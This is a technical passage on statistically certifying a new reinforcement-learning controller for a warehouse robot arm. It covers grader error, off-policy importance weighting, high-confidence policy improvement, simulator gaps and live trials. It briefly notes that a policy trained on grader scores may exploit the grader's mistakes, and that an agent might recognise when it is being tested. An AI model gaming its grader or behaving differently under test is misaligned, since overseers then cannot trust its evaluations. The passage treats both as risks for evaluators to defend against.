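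The audit must include the new policy's own rollouts. A grader that rarely misjudges the baseline may often misjudge a policy that fails in unfamiliar ways, particularly if the engineer trained that policy on the grader's scores. Such training rewards any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the grader's mistakes.

Even random errors that affect both policies equally hide part of the loss. If the grader flips each result with probability η, the difference between the average scores shrinks from L to (1 − 2η)L. If η is at most 0.1, the evaluator can correct for this by dividing a positive U by 0.8, which turns 0.020 into 0.025. If the evaluator didn't know that the errors were random and equally common for both policies, they would have to add 0.2 to U instead.

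A valid certificate doesn't help if the safety budget it uses is wrong, and no statistical method can determine which budget is right. In *CORE-RL*, the verdict depended heavily on this choice. For the TRPO-Lag policy on the point robot, the upper bound on the failure rate, averaged over nine levels of adversarial disturbance, was 3.3% with a budget of 100 per episode, 20% with a budget of 50, and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

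### When the new policy is too dangerous to run

So far the evaluator has been free to run the new policy. If even a few trials could injure someone, the only available data may be rollouts of the baseline. Off-policy evaluation uses these to estimate the new policy's value, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than the baseline to produce.

At each step of a logged episode, the evaluator divides the probability that the new policy would have chosen the logged action by the probability that the baseline chose it, then multiplies these ratios across steps to get the weight w. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the average of wG over the baseline's episodes equals V_d. This requires a baseline that chooses its actions at random, with known probabilities.

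The weights can become very large. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at each of ten steps, while the new policy always picks a particular one. The ratio at each step is 2 if the logged action matches and 0 if it doesn't. Only one episode in 1,024 matches at every step, and it gets a weight of 2^10 = 1,024. The range of the weighted returns grows from 1 to 1,024, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about a million times as many episodes. If V_b is known, a half-width of 0.05 then requires about 630 million rollouts instead of 600.

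Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduced this problem by capping the weighted returns, which is safe for the same reason as capping the deployed policy's own returns. Lowering the cap narrows the range but discards more of the value, so they used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound.

One test of the method used a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, with 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was 316 and the average was 0.191.

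| Method | 95% lower limit on the new policy's value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with a cap | 0.154 |

An evaluator certifying a small loss can avoid the cap. Each logged episode gives a difference of G − wG, whose mean is L. With returns between 0 and 1, this difference is never above 1, and a betting bound on the loss needs only that upper limit. The result is still limited by how much the logs show about the new policy. In the coin-tossing example, only about 98 of 100,000 episodes match the new policy throughout.

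If the baseline never takes some action that the new policy would take, the weighted returns underestimate V_d. The lower limit is still valid, but it may be too low to be useful. If the baseline always picks the same action in a given situation, the logs contain no data on the alternatives.

### Choosing a safer policy from old data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that also uses the logs to look for a better policy. The algorithm picks one candidate using a fifth of the episodes and tests it on the other four fifths. It returns the candidate if the lower limit on its value clears a threshold set by the user, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. For a small-loss claim, the threshold could be the baseline's known value minus the tolerance.

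The version with a distribution-free bound is called "safe". Versions with a t-test or a bootstrap need less data but are only "semi-safe", because they add an assumption that may be false. In simulations with heavy-tailed data and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the distribution-free bound never failed in 100,000 trials at each sample size, while the bootstrap failed about 5% of the time. This suggests that the full guarantee requires a lot of extra data here, but the simulations covered only one kind of distribution.

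The algorithm can also search among mixtures of the baseline and the new policy. Staying close to the baseline keeps the largest weights much smaller. If the mixture follows the new policy's probabilities 10% of the time and the baseline's 90% of the time, a ratio of 2 falls to 1.1, and the largest weight over ten steps falls from 1,024 to 2.6. The resulting guarantee covers only the mixture, so the warehouse would have to collect new data before changing the policy again.

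All these methods assume that future conditions resemble those in the logs. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption fails, and note that advertising companies often retrain their policies every day because conditions change.

Later methods use logged data to bound the whole distribution of returns, including its worst tail. Another approach bounds the change in value using the difference between the two policies instead of the logged returns of individual episodes. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of this kind for a policy that the operator adjusts after training. The bound subtracts a penalty equal to the product of 2γ/(1 − γ)², the largest difference in action probabilities, and the largest average one-step advantage of the adjusted policy.

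At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 19,800. Even with a difference of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, the penalty is 198. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is more than the largest possible return, which is 100. Hossain and colleagues call the bound too loose to predict returns and base their conclusions on 3,900 simulated episodes.

### Trials in simulation and on live orders

Simulated rollouts are safe and easy to run, but the certificate then covers only the loss in simulation. Extending it to the real arm requires a bound on how much the loss differs between the simulator and the real arm. If that difference is at most κ, the real loss is at most U + κ. Running the baseline in both settings checks only the baseline's contribution to the difference. The new network's contribution could still be large if it learned to exploit a fault in the simulator.

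Small simulator errors at each step add up over an episode. If the simulator's next-step distribution is within 0.001 of the real one in total variation distance, up to 45% of 600-step episodes can differ from real ones. The general correction would add 0.90 to U. A simulator therefore rarely supports a useful distribution-free bound on the real loss, though it is good for finding failures and rejecting bad networks.

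A live trial on a small share of orders avoids this gap. Each order is randomly assigned to one of the two controllers, so both face the same live mix. If nothing marks the trial orders, an agent also can't recognise that it is being tested.

If the warehouse handles 10,000 orders a day and sends 2% of them to the network, the direct Hoeffding bound reaches a half-width of 0.05 after 612 network orders, or just over three days. If the network's true loss were 0.20, those orders would include about 122 extra failures, costing about $245.

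The trial assumes that orders handled by one controller do not affect the other. If the network leaves a bin in disorder, the baseline may fail on the next item, which makes the network's loss look smaller. The trial also assumes that its three days are typical of later ones and that performance does not change as the network's share of orders grows. Two workers may easily clear up after failed picks when the network handles 2% of orders but fall behind when it handles all of them.

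Such a trial is also too short to rule out rare accidents, so the mechanical stop has to be in place before it starts.
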